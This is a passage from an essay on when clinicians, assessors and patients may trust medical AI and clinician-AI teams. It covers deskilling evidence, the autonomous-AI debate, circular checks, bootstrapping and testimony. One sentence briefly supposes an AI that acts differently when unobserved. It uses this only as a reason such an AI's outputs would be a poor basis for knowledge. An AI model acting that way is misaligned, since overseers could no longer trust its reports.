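The main direct evidence in Sánchez's review comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four endoscopy centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it for other procedures. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

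Exposure to AI was not randomized in this study, and the two groups of patients came from different months, so the second group may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers still found the drop after adjusting for some differences between the groups, but three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. The study is a reason to monitor how clinicians perform without AI, but it is weak evidence about how much skill they will lose.

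Even a moderate loss could reverse a team's advantage. Suppose that after two years of working with the system, Brook corrects only 10% of the AI's mistakes instead of 30%, and nothing else changes. Her team would be right 882 + 10 = 892 times in 1,000, or 89.2%, which is worse than the AI alone. The hospital's original measurement would not show this. Testing the clinicians without the AI might, but the most direct check is to measure the team again.

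AI's effect on learners seems to depend on how they use it. Bihorac describes a preprint from China about fourth-year medical students, who tried to diagnose a difficult case a week after the researchers took the AI tools away. Of those who had worked only with an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% were correct, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. These figures come from a single case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 randomised students. Still, they are evidence that using AI doesn't always leave people less able to work without it.

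### The dispute over removing the doctor

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. In their view, people who step in to correct the AI's errors will probably make the results worse. They hold that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

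The four authors cite the meta-analysis of 106 experiments and GPT-4's score of 92% when working alone. They add that experts often distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that deskilling will make supervisors worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and that nearly all the data come from written or simulated cases. One of the four authors runs a company that offers AI-based care, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

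The general rule behind the argument can fail, since Brook improves on an AI that is more accurate than she is. The rule may still describe most real teams. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the clinicians did not beat the AI even with a system designed for collaboration. The essay's conclusion is plausible for tasks on which the AI is much more accurate than its supervisor, because a supervisor who spoils more than a very few correct answers will make the results worse than the AI's own. But the trial by Goh and colleagues is poor evidence for that conclusion, since its physicians weren't supervising GPT-4's answers.

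Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He doubts that patients can supply those facts, citing the trial by Bean and colleagues. Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, which Wachter published in September 2026. They object that the trial's participants were passing on someone else's symptoms. They argue that a person who really had the worst headache of their life would tell the chatbot so, and would not call it a "bad headache".

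This is a fair criticism of the trial's finding about missing information. It applies less to the other finding, that people left out relevant conditions the chatbot had already mentioned, because patients who consult an AI without a doctor still have to understand its advice and act on it.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a study by Zeltzer of 461 real patient visits. An AI interviewed the patients in an online chat and recommended treatments, and physicians who had access to its recommendations then made their own. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. The study is closer to a test of supervision than any trial with written cases. But the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and better recommendations don't always lead to better health.

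In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji uses the Kenyan trial to make the point about patients' health, since records improved in the trial but the rate of treatment failure did not. He wants real-world comparisons that measure patients' outcomes before AI replaces clinicians or their teams. The trial shows why higher scores for diagnosis are not enough, but it can't settle whether to remove the clinician, because no patient in it received care from the AI alone.

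Other physicians defend their role on grounds that have little to do with accuracy. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said he did not think performing a diagnostic test was really the practice of medicine (Owens, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They could be right even if supervision lowers accuracy. But a hospital that keeps a doctor in charge for accountability shouldn't tell patients that this makes the diagnosis more likely to be correct unless it has measured the effect.

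Some autonomous systems have passed prospective tests. Sánchez describes one that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. In a trial with 900 people, with no specialist checking its readings, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and met the targets set for the US Food and Drug Administration. This result supports using the system without a specialist where those error rates are acceptable. The trial does not show whether a specialist would have improved or worsened them.

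All the chatbot trials in this dispute used old models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have had several more capable successors. A newer model might lose less information by asking patients better questions, or it might be so persuasive that doctors stop checking it. The trials identify where teams can fail, but their percentages do not carry over to a team with a current model.

### What each kind of study can support

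An assessor who reads that "studies show the AI works" should find out what the studies compared.

| Design | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone on exam questions or complete cases | The AI's accuracy on those inputs | How accurate people are when they use it |
| AI with simulated users, as in one part of the study by Bean and colleagues | How the AI performs with those simulations | How it performs with people |
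| People with and without AI on written cases, plus the AI alone, as in the trial by Goh and colleagues | Whether the team beats either partner on those cases | Whether patients benefit |
| Planted errors, as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues | How well people catch errors of that kind | The team's accuracy when errors are rarer |
| Randomised use in ordinary care, as in the trials by Agweyu and colleagues and Gommers and colleagues | Whether the whole procedure improves on usual care there | Whether the AI alone would do better |
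| Performance before and after AI arrives, as in the Polish colonoscopy study | That skills may be changing | Whether the AI caused the change |

Most hospitals need to know whether a new procedure improves on the present one, and a randomised trial in ordinary care is the most direct way to find out. A hospital needs results for the AI alone only if it wants to claim complementarity or is considering removing the clinician.

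A trial's size matters as well as its design. On 1,000 X-rays, Brook corrects 30 of the AI's answers and spoils 18, so her team is right 12 more times than the AI. If the team and the AI were equally accurate, a gap of at least 12 in either direction among the 48 changed answers would arise by chance about 11% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the hospital has not shown that Brook improves on the AI. It would need roughly 2,600 X-rays to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of this size.

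## Checks that presuppose the reliability they are meant to confirm

A test on 2,600 X-rays takes time and money, so a hospital may look for easier ways to check that the fracture reader works. It could keep a log of the AI's answers, or count how often clinicians agree with them. Some such checks add nothing, however often the hospital repeats them, because they support the AI's reliability only for someone who already has grounds to believe the AI is reliable.

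### How warrant passes from premise to conclusion

In transmission of warrant, a conclusion becomes justified because of the justification for its premise. The philosopher Crispin Wright gives the example of Jones, who ate a large risotto made with a poisonous toadstool three hours ago. Someone who learns this has good reason to believe that Jones has absorbed a lethal dose, and can conclude that he will soon die.

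Moretti and Piazza, in *When warrant transmits and when it doesn’t*, propose three conditions that are necessary for transmission and together sufficient for it:

1. The evidence justifies the premise, and the person knows that the premise entails the conclusion.
2. The conclusion gains justification. It may become justified for the first time, gain new support that would have been enough without the old, or become more strongly justified than before.
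3. The gain depends on the inference. It would not have occurred if the evidence had not justified the premise, or if the person had not known that the premise entails the conclusion.

New support can be valuable even for something a person already has good reason to believe. A passenger travelling from London to Edinburgh sees a station sign that reads "Newcastle upon Tyne". Five minutes later, the ticket controller tells him that the train has not reached Scotland. The sign had already given him reason to believe that he was not in Edinburgh, and the controller may not have made him more confident. But if he later reads that hooligans have been putting up Newcastle signs in Edinburgh station, the controller's word still supports his belief.

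### Closure without transmission

The principle of closure is that anyone who has justification for a premise, and knows that it entails a conclusion, has justification for the conclusion too. Transmission also requires at least some of the justification for the conclusion to come from the premise, so closure can hold where transmission fails.

Wright's best-known example concerns Jessica and Jocelyn, twins whom nobody can tell apart by looking. Someone who knows this sees a girl who looks just like Jessica, believes that she is Jessica, and validly concludes that she is not Jocelyn. But the girl's looks are a reason to think she is Jessica only for someone who already has a reason to think she is not Jocelyn, such as knowing that Jocelyn is abroad. The inference adds nothing to that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a case in which the girl shows a passport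 in Jessica's name. The passport is a reason to think she is Jessica even for someone with no prior view about Jocelyn, so the justification transmits to the conclusion that she is not Jocelyn.

Wright explains such failures with his information-dependence template. Evidence often supports a claim only together with background information. For instance, a boiling kettle is evidence that its contents are at about 100°C only for someone with reason to think that it holds water and is not on a high mountain. Transmission fails when the claim entails part of the background information that the evidence depends on.

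The same thing happens when a clinician reasons as follows:

- Evidence: the AI answers "no fracture".
- Premise: there is no fracture.
- Conclusion: the AI has not missed a fracture here.

The premise entails the conclusion. On the developers' images, 90% of "no fracture" answers were right, so the clinician has fairly good justification for the premise and, by closure, for the conclusion. But that justification comes from the developers' test and was available before she looked at the screen. If she worries that the AI has missed a hairline crack in this wrist, its answer cannot reassure her, because a missed crack would have produced the same answer.

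A later CT scan is like the passport. A clear scan supports "there is no fracture" even if she has no view about the AI, and from that she can infer "the AI has not missed one". The scan depends on its own background information, so she can't use it in the same way to show that the scan itself has not missed a fracture.

Marc Alspector-Kelly's account of these failures, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, gives assessors a practical way to test any check on an AI. They can ask whether the check would have given the same result if the AI had been wrong. Asking an informant "are you sincere?" fails this test, because a liar will say "yes" just as an honest informant will.

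### The same argument in probabilities

The AI missed 50 fractures in the developers' 1,000 images, so before it reads another such image, the chance that it will miss a fracture is 5%. All 50 misses were among the 500 images for which it answered "no fracture", so once it gives that answer, the chance of a miss is 50/500, or 10%. The answer raises the probability of the premise, "there is no fracture", from 50% to 90%, but lowers the probability of the conclusion, "the AI has not missed one", from 95% to 90%.

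Something similar holds for any error rate, because every missed fracture produces the answer "no fracture":

Pr(miss given "no fracture") = Pr(miss) / Pr("no fracture") = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10

Dividing by a probability can't make a number smaller, so the answer never lowers the chance of a miss. A clear CT scan can lower it. Suppose scans of those 500 patients would reveal 45 of the 50 missed fractures and correctly clear the 450 intact bones. Of the 455 patients with a clear scan, 5 would have a fracture that the AI missed, so a clear scan reduces the chance of a miss from 10% to about 1.1%.

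Several philosophers have tried to state Wright's template as a general rule about probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Formalizations of the Information-Dependence Template* reviews their attempts. Okasha proposed in 2004 that the evidence must raise the probability of the premise when the conclusion is assumed, and must not raise it otherwise. The fracture reader does not fit this rule, since its answer raises the probability of an intact bone from 50% to 90% without anyone assuming the conclusion.

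Chandler's 2010 model fits better. In it, a belief is justified if the evidence raises its probability and takes it above some threshold. Transmission fails if the evidence does this for the premise but does not raise the probability of the conclusion. With a threshold of 75%, the fracture argument fails in this way. But Chandler's version of the template is too broad. It requires the conclusion to have been above the threshold already, and evidence can still raise the probability of such a conclusion.

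Moretti and Piazza use that possibility to build a counterexample to Wright. A box holds 20 balls, of which 9 are black, 7 are red and 4 are white. Five of the red balls and one of the white balls are heavy. A blindfolded person draws a ball, feels that it is heavy, infers that it is red, and concludes that it is black or red. The threshold for justified belief is again 75%. Before the person feels the weight, the conclusion has a probability of 16/20, or 80%, so it is already justified. Since five of the six heavy balls are red, feeling the weight raises the probability of the premise that the ball is red from 35% to 83%, and the probability of the conclusion also rises to 83%.

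Suppose she had drawn from another box, with 9 black balls, 1 red and 10 white, in which only the red ball and five of the white ones are heavy. The conclusion would have had a prior probability of only 50%, and a heavy ball would have been red only one time in six. So if the conclusion had not been justified beforehand, the ball's weight would not have justified the premise. This dependence seems to be Wright's condition for transmission failure, yet the conclusion gained support in the original case. Wright had suggested that such a gain was impossible because the support for the premise could not exceed the prior support for the conclusion.

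Moretti and Piazza consider three replies that a defender of Wright could give. She could reject the use of probabilities, but they think the example is persuasive without exact numbers. She could also say that the weight's support for "red" depends more fundamentally on the proportion of heavy balls that are red than on the prior justification for "black or red". The reply they find most natural is to add a requirement, so that transmission fails if the premise's support depends on the conclusion's prior support *and* the evidence does not raise the probability of the conclusion. The arguments about the twins and the missed fracture both fail by this standard. A partly circular check may therefore still be useful to an assessor, but she has to work out whether its result makes reliability more probable.

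### Bootstrapping

A hospital might hope to confirm an AI system's reliability from many of its answers, since one answer isn't enough. Jonathan Vogel described the problem with this in 2000, using the example of a driver called Roxanne. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out the example step by step. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She can also see the gauge, so she notes that this time it reads "full" and the tank is full. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

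A clinician would be bootstrapping if she read the AI's answer on each of 1,000 X-rays, believed it, and recorded it as correct. Her log would show 1,000 correct answers even though the system gets about 900 right, and it would show the same for a program that tossed a coin.

Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her generalising from past cases are all reliable, so a simple reliabilist has to accept that her conclusion is justified. William Alston, a reliabilist, accepted something close to this about perception. We can check the track record of our senses only by using our senses, but Alston held that this record could still justify us in trusting them, provided they are reliable. He added that a believer in crystal balls could say the same. If crystal-gazing is reliable, its own track record can show that it is. The procedure therefore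 does not help anyone tell good sources from bad ones, which is the purpose of a hospital's check.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the difficulty extends well beyond reliabilism. Any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable seems to let them establish its reliability in Roxanne's way. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it would avoid this problem. But if they can discover that it is reliable only by first knowing that some of its outputs are true, they need another source to check those outputs. That source needs checking too, and eventually they run out of sources.

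That regress is a serious threat to trust in perception or memory, for which we have no complete substitute. It is less serious for the fracture-reading AI, because the hospital can compare the AI's answers with CT scans, surgical findings and the patient's recovery. These checks still rely on other evidence, but they don't assume that the AI is reliable.

Philosophers disagree about which step of Roxanne's reasoning goes wrong. Barnett (2013), in *What’s the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, sets out the steps for ten days of readings:

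1. Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full on the first day.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was correct that day.
3. If that holds for each day, she is justified in believing that it made no errors in ten days.
4. If so, she is justified in believing that it is reliable.

Someone who accepts the first step but rejects the second has to say that Roxanne may believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, yet remain undecided about whether the gauge is correct. Someone who rejects only the last step has to say that she may believe the gauge was correct ten times out of ten, yet remain undecided about whether it is reliable. Barnett finds both positions hard to defend and thinks the mistake is in the first step. In his view, Roxanne was never justified in believing the gauge, because she had no prior reason to think it reliable. On this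 view, bootstrapping has the same flaw as any other case of trusting an unchecked source.

The third step is also weak when the source is fallible. A clinician who is 90% sure of each of ten answers should be only about 35% sure that all ten are right, if the errors are independent (0.9^10 ≈ 0.349). Over 1,000 answers, she should expect about 100 mistakes. Her log is perfect because she records each probable answer as certain. If she recorded her uncertainty, she would get back the 90% she started with.

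Other philosophers have looked for a rule that bans bad bootstrapping but still lets people trust some sources without checking them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals. One bans "No Lose Investigations", which could never count against the hypothesis being tested. Roxanne's notes are an example, since no reading could lead her to record an error. The other, from Jonathan Weisberg, bans reasoning in which the conclusion is more probable given the intermediate conclusions than given the original evidence. Roxanne's original evidence is only a list of gauge readings, which provides little support for the gauge's accuracy, whereas her intermediate conclusions are about how much fuel was in the tank. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that Weisberg's ban is too broad and that more modest restrictions are enough to rule out Roxanne's reasoning.

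The rule against investigations that cannot fail is the easier one for a hospital to apply. It also covers a more direct kind of circularity, which Barnett illustrates with Raymond, a traveller on an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes, but a knave would also have said yes.

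A user who asks a chatbot whether its last answer was right may be in Raymond's position. The reply is evidence that the answer was right only if the chatbot confirms right answers more often than wrong ones. A similar condition applies when a user repeats a question and gets the same answer.

### Conservatives and liberals

With this diagnosis, Barnett takes a side in an older dispute about perception. The dispute is over whether someone who seems to see a hand in front of her needs a separate reason to think she isn't hallucinating before she can justifiably believe there is a hand. Wright says she does, a view philosophers call conservatism. James Pryor defends the liberal alternative, which he calls dogmatism. He holds that the experience justifies the belief by itself, as long as she has no reason to suspect that something is wrong.

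The main objection to Pryor uses the same arithmetic as the missed-fracture example. White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that an appearance justifies a belief only if the person has independent justification for rejecting the deceptive possibilities that would produce the same appearance. *A Puzzle for Dogmatism* gives the example of a table that looks red. The table may be red, white in ordinary light, or white in red light, with initial probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The red appearance rules out a white table in ordinary light and leaves the other two possibilities in their original ratio of three to one. The probability that the table is red therefore rises to 75%. But the probability that it is not a white table in red light falls from 83.3% to 75%, so looking at the table can't be what justifies someone in dismissing that possibility.

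Defenders of dogmatism have challenged the use of probability here. Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, denies that the view is inconsistent with a Bayesian account of evidence. Kung, in *On having no reason*, objects to the principle that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it raises its probability. For example, a clinician who knows nothing about a clinic might put the chance of a fracture at 50% simply because there are two possibilities. If records then show that half of the clinic's patients have a fracture, her figure stays at 50%, but she now has a reason for it. Kung's point is good for people who start in complete ignorance, but it offers little help to a user of the fracture reader, because the reader's error rates are known and the user's probabilities therefore rest on evidence.

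Conservatives must, in turn, explain without circularity where the prior justification comes from. Wright (2007) argues in *The Perils of Dogmatism* that conservatism need not lead to scepticism if people may rationally rely on certain presuppositions from the start. Wright calls this justification "entitlement". It does not depend on evidence, and it covers very general assumptions such as the existence of a material world. Annalisa Coliva's position, which falls between the two sides, is that people must make such assumptions but need no justification for them.

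If a clinician finds an unlabelled fracture program on a ward computer, a conservative would tell her not to believe its answers until she has independent grounds to think it reliable. Someone who extended liberalism to instruments would let her believe them until she had a reason for doubt. The two would disagree in the same way if the hospital replaced its scanner and nobody had yet reported any trouble.

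The extension from perception to instruments is doubtful, however. Pryor argues that experiences directly justify beliefs about what they present. The clinician's experience presents the words "no fracture" on a screen, so she needs some link between those words and the bone. Someone can therefore be a liberal about eyesight and a conservative about software. Even a liberal about software has to respond to reasons for doubt, and these are easy to find for medical AI. Developers publish error rates, and such systems can perform differently on new equipment. A liberal clinician who knows this should want a test on the new scanner almost as much as a conservative would.

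Both sides also agree that once a real doubt about the AI arises, its own answers can't remove that doubt. If a memo reports that the AI misreads images from the new scanner, the clinician can't restore her trust by running more of those images through the AI and noting its answers, because the memo gives her reason to doubt those answers too. She needs evidence from another source, such as CT scans of some of the same patients.

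### When a clinician agrees with the AI

The most common source of outside evidence is a second reader. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of X-rays and the clinician on 80%, and their errors are independent. Of 1,000 X-rays, the AI reads 900 correctly, and the clinician agrees on 80% of these, or 720. The AI reads 100 incorrectly, and the clinician makes the same mistake on 20% of these, or 20. They agree on 740 X-rays and are right on 720 of them, or 97.3%.

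If she always copies the AI, they agree on all 1,000 and are right on 900, or 90%. Her agreement adds nothing.

Now suppose that she copies the AI on a random half of the X-rays and reads the other half herself. On the 500 she copies, she and the AI always agree, and they are right 450 times. On the other 500, they agree and are right 360 times, and agree and are wrong 10 times. In total they agree on 870 X-rays and are right on 810 of those, or 93.1%.

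The odds that the AI is right start at 9 to 1. When she reads for herself, she agrees with 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so her agreement multiplies the odds by four, to 36 to 1. When she copies half the time, she agrees with 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so her agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

Her answers can also fail to be independent of the AI's even if she never sees them. Suppose that hairline cracks are hard for both of them. She is still right on 800 X-rays, but she makes the same mistake on 60 of the AI's 100 errors, instead of the 20 expected if their errors were independent. Her other 140 mistakes are on X-rays that the AI reads correctly, so they agree on the correct answer for 760.

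| How the clinician reads | Agreements per 1,000 | Correct agreements | Share correct | Agreement multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For herself, with independent errors | 740 | 720 | 97.3% | 4 |
| Copies the AI in half of cases | 870 | 810 | 93.1% | 1.5 |
| For herself, with shared errors | 820 | 760 | 92.7% | 1.4 |
| Copies the AI in every case | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 1 |

In these examples, agreement is most informative where it is least common. Two readers who are right 90% and 80% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on only 74% of cases. If a hospital reports 95% agreement between its clinicians and the AI, that figure alone does not confirm that the AI works, because the excess could come from shared errors or from copying, which is one form of automation bias. It could also have a better cause, since the AI's answer may prompt the clinician to look again and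 see the break for herself.

The hospital can separate these possibilities by having clinicians read a sample of X-rays without seeing the AI's answers. If they agree with the AI on 82% of the sample, shared errors are a likely explanation for the excess over 74%. If agreement rises further once they can see its answers, the hospital can use CT scans to check whether the clinicians accept its mistakes as readily as its correct answers.

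A disagreement is just as informative when the clinician often copies the AI, because she can disagree only on X-rays she has read for herself. If she reads every X-ray herself, they disagree on 260 and the AI is right on 180 of those, or 69%. If she copies half the time, they disagree on 130 and the AI is right on 90, which is again 69%. Her disagreement should therefore reduce confidence in the AI's answer from 90% to 69% in both cases. Her agreement should raise it to 97.3% if she reads every X-ray herself, but only to 93.1% if she copies half the time.

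All these figures are averages over both answers. In the walk-in clinic, only 5% of patients have a fracture. If the clinician is equally accurate on broken and intact bones, independent readers would agree on "fracture" for 36 of the 50 patients who have one and 19 of the 950 who do not. Their joint "fracture" answer would be right 36 times out of 55, or about 65%, which is about twice the rate for the AI's answer alone but far below 97.3%.

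### Signs of a dependent check

An assessor should suspect that a check depends on the AI it is meant to test in the following cases:

- The people who wrote the reference answers saw the AI's output or used the same AI to produce them. If they accepted all of the fracture reader's 900 correct answers and 60 of its 100 mistakes, it would score 96%.
- Only patients whom the AI flags receive a follow-up scan. In the walk-in clinic, scans would then reveal the 95 false alarms but none of the 5 missed fractures, and the AI would appear to catch every break.
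- The track record counts an answer as correct because a clinician accepted it or because nobody complained.
- A second AI confirms the first one's answers, but it learned from those answers or from the same labelled images.
- The only evidence for an answer is the system's own confidence score or explanation, and nobody has compared these with known outcomes.
- Clinicians agree with the AI much more often when they can see its answer than when they can't, and nobody has checked whether the extra agreements are correct.
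- Nobody can describe a result that would have counted against the system.

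## When someone who never used the system may believe the result

Brook reads a patient's X-ray at the walk-in clinic with the AI's help and tells him that his wrist is broken. He leaves with it in plaster. He is a third party to the judgement, since he could not have judged the image himself and has no CT scan to compare with her answer. His employer and his insurer are third parties too. They learn of the fracture from a letter and know even less than he does about how she reached her answer.

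Ferrario and colleagues hold that a third party is justified in accepting a team's answer if and only if a reliable interaction between the person and the AI produced it. One of their examples is Jack, a mathematics student who does his exercises with a free chatbot. The chatbot skips assumptions and sometimes invents steps, but Jack makes it show its working and compares the results with his textbooks. He often catches its mistakes, and its answers sometimes lead him to correct his own. His classmate Lloyd has forgotten the homework and asks Jack for help. Ferrario and colleagues think that Jack's record gives Lloyd reasons to accept the answers, though these reasons are weaker than they would be if someone had tested the chatbot thoroughly on mathematics.

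Under this definition, Lloyd is justified if Jack's way of working is reliable enough, even if Lloyd has no idea how Jack does his homework. This applies externalism to second-hand belief, and internalists will object to it as they do in the case of the clinician who finds an unlabelled program on a ward computer. But Lloyd and the patient have a person's testimony about the result, which the clinician lacked.

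### Reading an instrument and accepting testimony

Someone who reads a thermometer treats the height of the mercury as a sign of the temperature. The reading supports a belief about the temperature if the two are reliably connected. Internalists also require the reader to have grounds for thinking they are. Someone who asks a friend about the temperature relies on testimony. The friend means to inform the listener and is responsible for getting it right. Philosophers disagree about when a listener may believe testimony. Reductionists treat it as a kind of inference, so the listener must have reason to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists treat it as a basic source, like perception, which a listener may accept unless they have reason to doubt it.

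Chatbots fit neither model well. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind most accounts of testimony: the speaker intends to give it, others can hold the speaker to standards of rationality and responsibility, and listeners can trust the speaker. On the usual view, AI systems meet none of them. Jennifer Lackey counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey certain information, or if it is reasonably taken to do so. A chatbot's answer could meet the second condition, but Lackey also restricts testimony to persons. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that a listener who discovers that a machine produced the words may still have good reason to believe them.

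The instrument model has the opposite problem, because it deals with signs and indicators, whereas a chatbot produces sentences. Freiman therefore proposes a new category, "AI-testimony". The output must state something that can be true or false, the system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and people must experience it as similar to a human's words. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, replies that new categories do little to answer practical questions, such as when to rely on an AI's answer. He would keep the ordinary concept of testimony and reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while checking which similarities and differences matter to the question.

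Bell is right that classifying an output as AI-testimony does little to settle whether a listener may believe it. Suppose the hospital connects the same fracture reader to two displays. One shows the word "fracture", and the other tells the patient in a warm voice that his wrist is broken. Only the second gives AI-testimony, because it resembles a human speaker. Both make the same errors, so a listener who knows the error rates has equally good support from each. But Bell's approach carries its own risk. A human expert who says she is sure has often earned some extra confidence, while a chatbot that says it is sure deserves only as much as its calibration supports.

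The patient with the plaster cast depends on both kinds of source, a person (Brook) and an instrument she used (the AI). If she examined the image, he has her testimony, which draws on the AI, but if she only glanced at the screen and repeated its answer, he has just the instrument's reading. He can't tell from what she says which she did, and it matters a great deal to him because the AI's "fracture" answers in this clinic are right only 32% of the time by themselves.

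### Whether a source without beliefs can pass on knowledge

Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* examines a family of principles based on the intuitive idea that nobody can pass on knowledge they do not have. Counter-closure goes from a conclusion back to its source, the reverse of closure. For testimony, it holds that if someone knows a thing solely because a speaker told them, the speaker must know it too. Knowledge is usually taken to require belief, so if AI systems have no beliefs, the principle implies that nobody can know anything solely because an AI told them.

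Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who does not believe the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately from reliable sources. Her pupils believe what she tells them, and Lackey holds that they gain knowledge that Stella lacks. Baggio argues that an AI can take Stella's place. In his example, an imaginary system, HealthBot-X, analyses the records of Tom, who has had unexplained weakness and episodes of paralysis for over five years. It suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors accept the diagnosis, and treatment helps him.

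The HealthBot-X case is less clear than Stella's. Counter-closure applies only to beliefs that rest *solely* on what the source said, but Tom's doctors reviewed HealthBot-X's suggestion and confirmed it. Baggio answers that the doctors gained a basic understanding from the AI alone and a fuller one from the test. But before the test, they may have had only a promising hypothesis.

A defender of counter-closure could also adopt a weaker principle, that the first person in a chain of testimony must know the thing even if later ones don't. Stella's pupils would then owe their knowledge to the biologists behind her textbook. Baggio's other AI example, AlphaFold, is harder to reconcile with this principle. AlphaFold predicted protein structures that biologists had not been able to work out, so no biologist was at the start of the chain. People who learn a structure from AlphaFold rely on its record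 with other proteins.

The objection that AI systems lack beliefs therefore fails whether or not their outputs count as testimony. If the outputs are not testimony, counter-closure for testimony does not apply, and people can learn from thermometers, which know nothing. If the outputs are testimony, Stella's case is a reason to reject that principle. Her pupils can learn from her because she sticks to good sources whatever she thinks of them. If she changed the lesson whenever the head teacher was out of the room, even her accurate lessons would be a poor basis for knowledge. An AI likewise needs something in place of belief that makes its answers depend on the facts, and third parties need evidence that the AI has it.

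Counter-closure also has a version for inference, and its counterexamples help explain when mistakes in a test report matter. In one, a man reads 2:58 on his watch and concludes that he is not late for a meeting at seven. The time is really 2:57, yet he seems to know that he is not late. Defenders of the principle reply that his knowledge does not depend on the false belief, since he has equally good grounds for a true one, that it is about three o'clock. On either view, a small error can be harmless. A patient who reads that the team is right 92% of the time, when the true figure is 91.2%, can still know that it is right more often than not. A second patient is worse off if he believes that the clinic uses a famous, well-tested system when it actually uses an obscure one that happens to be just as good. Baggio explains that only the first patient could fall back on a nearby true premise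 if he discovered his mistake.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that language models can relay truths reliably but argues that they lack reflective justification, which requires access to the reasons a claim is well founded. A commuter may cross a bridge without understanding the engineering, because engineers do understand it. Hila places language models with the commuter, since they pass on information that people have already justified. The danger is that people stop working out the reasons for themselves because the model is usually right, until too few can check it.

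Models no longer only relay what people have already justified. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered unpublished physics problems, and some of its answers exposed errors in the specialists' own solutions, so they can't all have been copies of justified human answers. Hila's concern about the people in the chain does not depend on models being only relays. If Brook stops examining images and copies the screen, the patient may still get a fairly reliable answer, but nobody he can ask will be able to say what in the image shows a fracture.

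### Trust and accountability

A reliable source may still leave third parties without anyone to hold responsible. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this is a serious problem for science:

1. Scientists work in teams and often lack the expertise to check what their colleagues have done.
2. They must therefore trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, and to make acceptable choices about which risks of error to take.
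3. Trust is more than reliance. A colleague who invents data betrays a scientist, while an instrument that breaks only disappoints her, so only those who can answer for their actions are suitable objects of trust.
4. When a scientist uses an instrument she doesn't understand, she trusts the people who built it and do understand it, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers.
5. Nobody fully understands how an essentially opaque AI system reaches its results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them.

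The scientist then depends on the system as heavily as on a colleague, but has nobody to trust. Koskinen illustrates the risk with a small printed patch of colours that makes image classifiers label whatever scene it appears in as a toaster. Researchers do not fully understand why it works. A scientist would notice if a system called a seagull a toaster, but she could easily miss a subtler mistake.

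Koskinen considers several replies. Durán and Formanek would point to testing and track records. Koskinen thinks this describes current practice well but concerns only reliance. Some philosophers treat a scientist and her instrument as one extended agent, with the human responsible for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if the human could respond when something went wrong, which opacity often prevents. Andy Clark drops this requirement because people don't monitor how their own memory works either.

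Koskinen argues that a scientist who makes a claim has to give public reasons that others can examine, and that a scientist relying on an opaque AI may have none to give. This replies to the objection that it is unfair to demand more of machines when human minds are opaque too, since scientists do not accept a claim because of what went on in a colleague's head. Koskinen does not object to using an opaque AI to find hypotheses that researchers then justify in some other way.

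The fifth step is the weakest, because people can take responsibility for something without fully understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they could defend this by pointing to its effects on patients. A hospital can likewise answer for choosing the fracture reader, testing the team, training the clinicians and reporting errors. If the hospital lies about the test, it betrays its patients. The test is also a public reason to believe the results.

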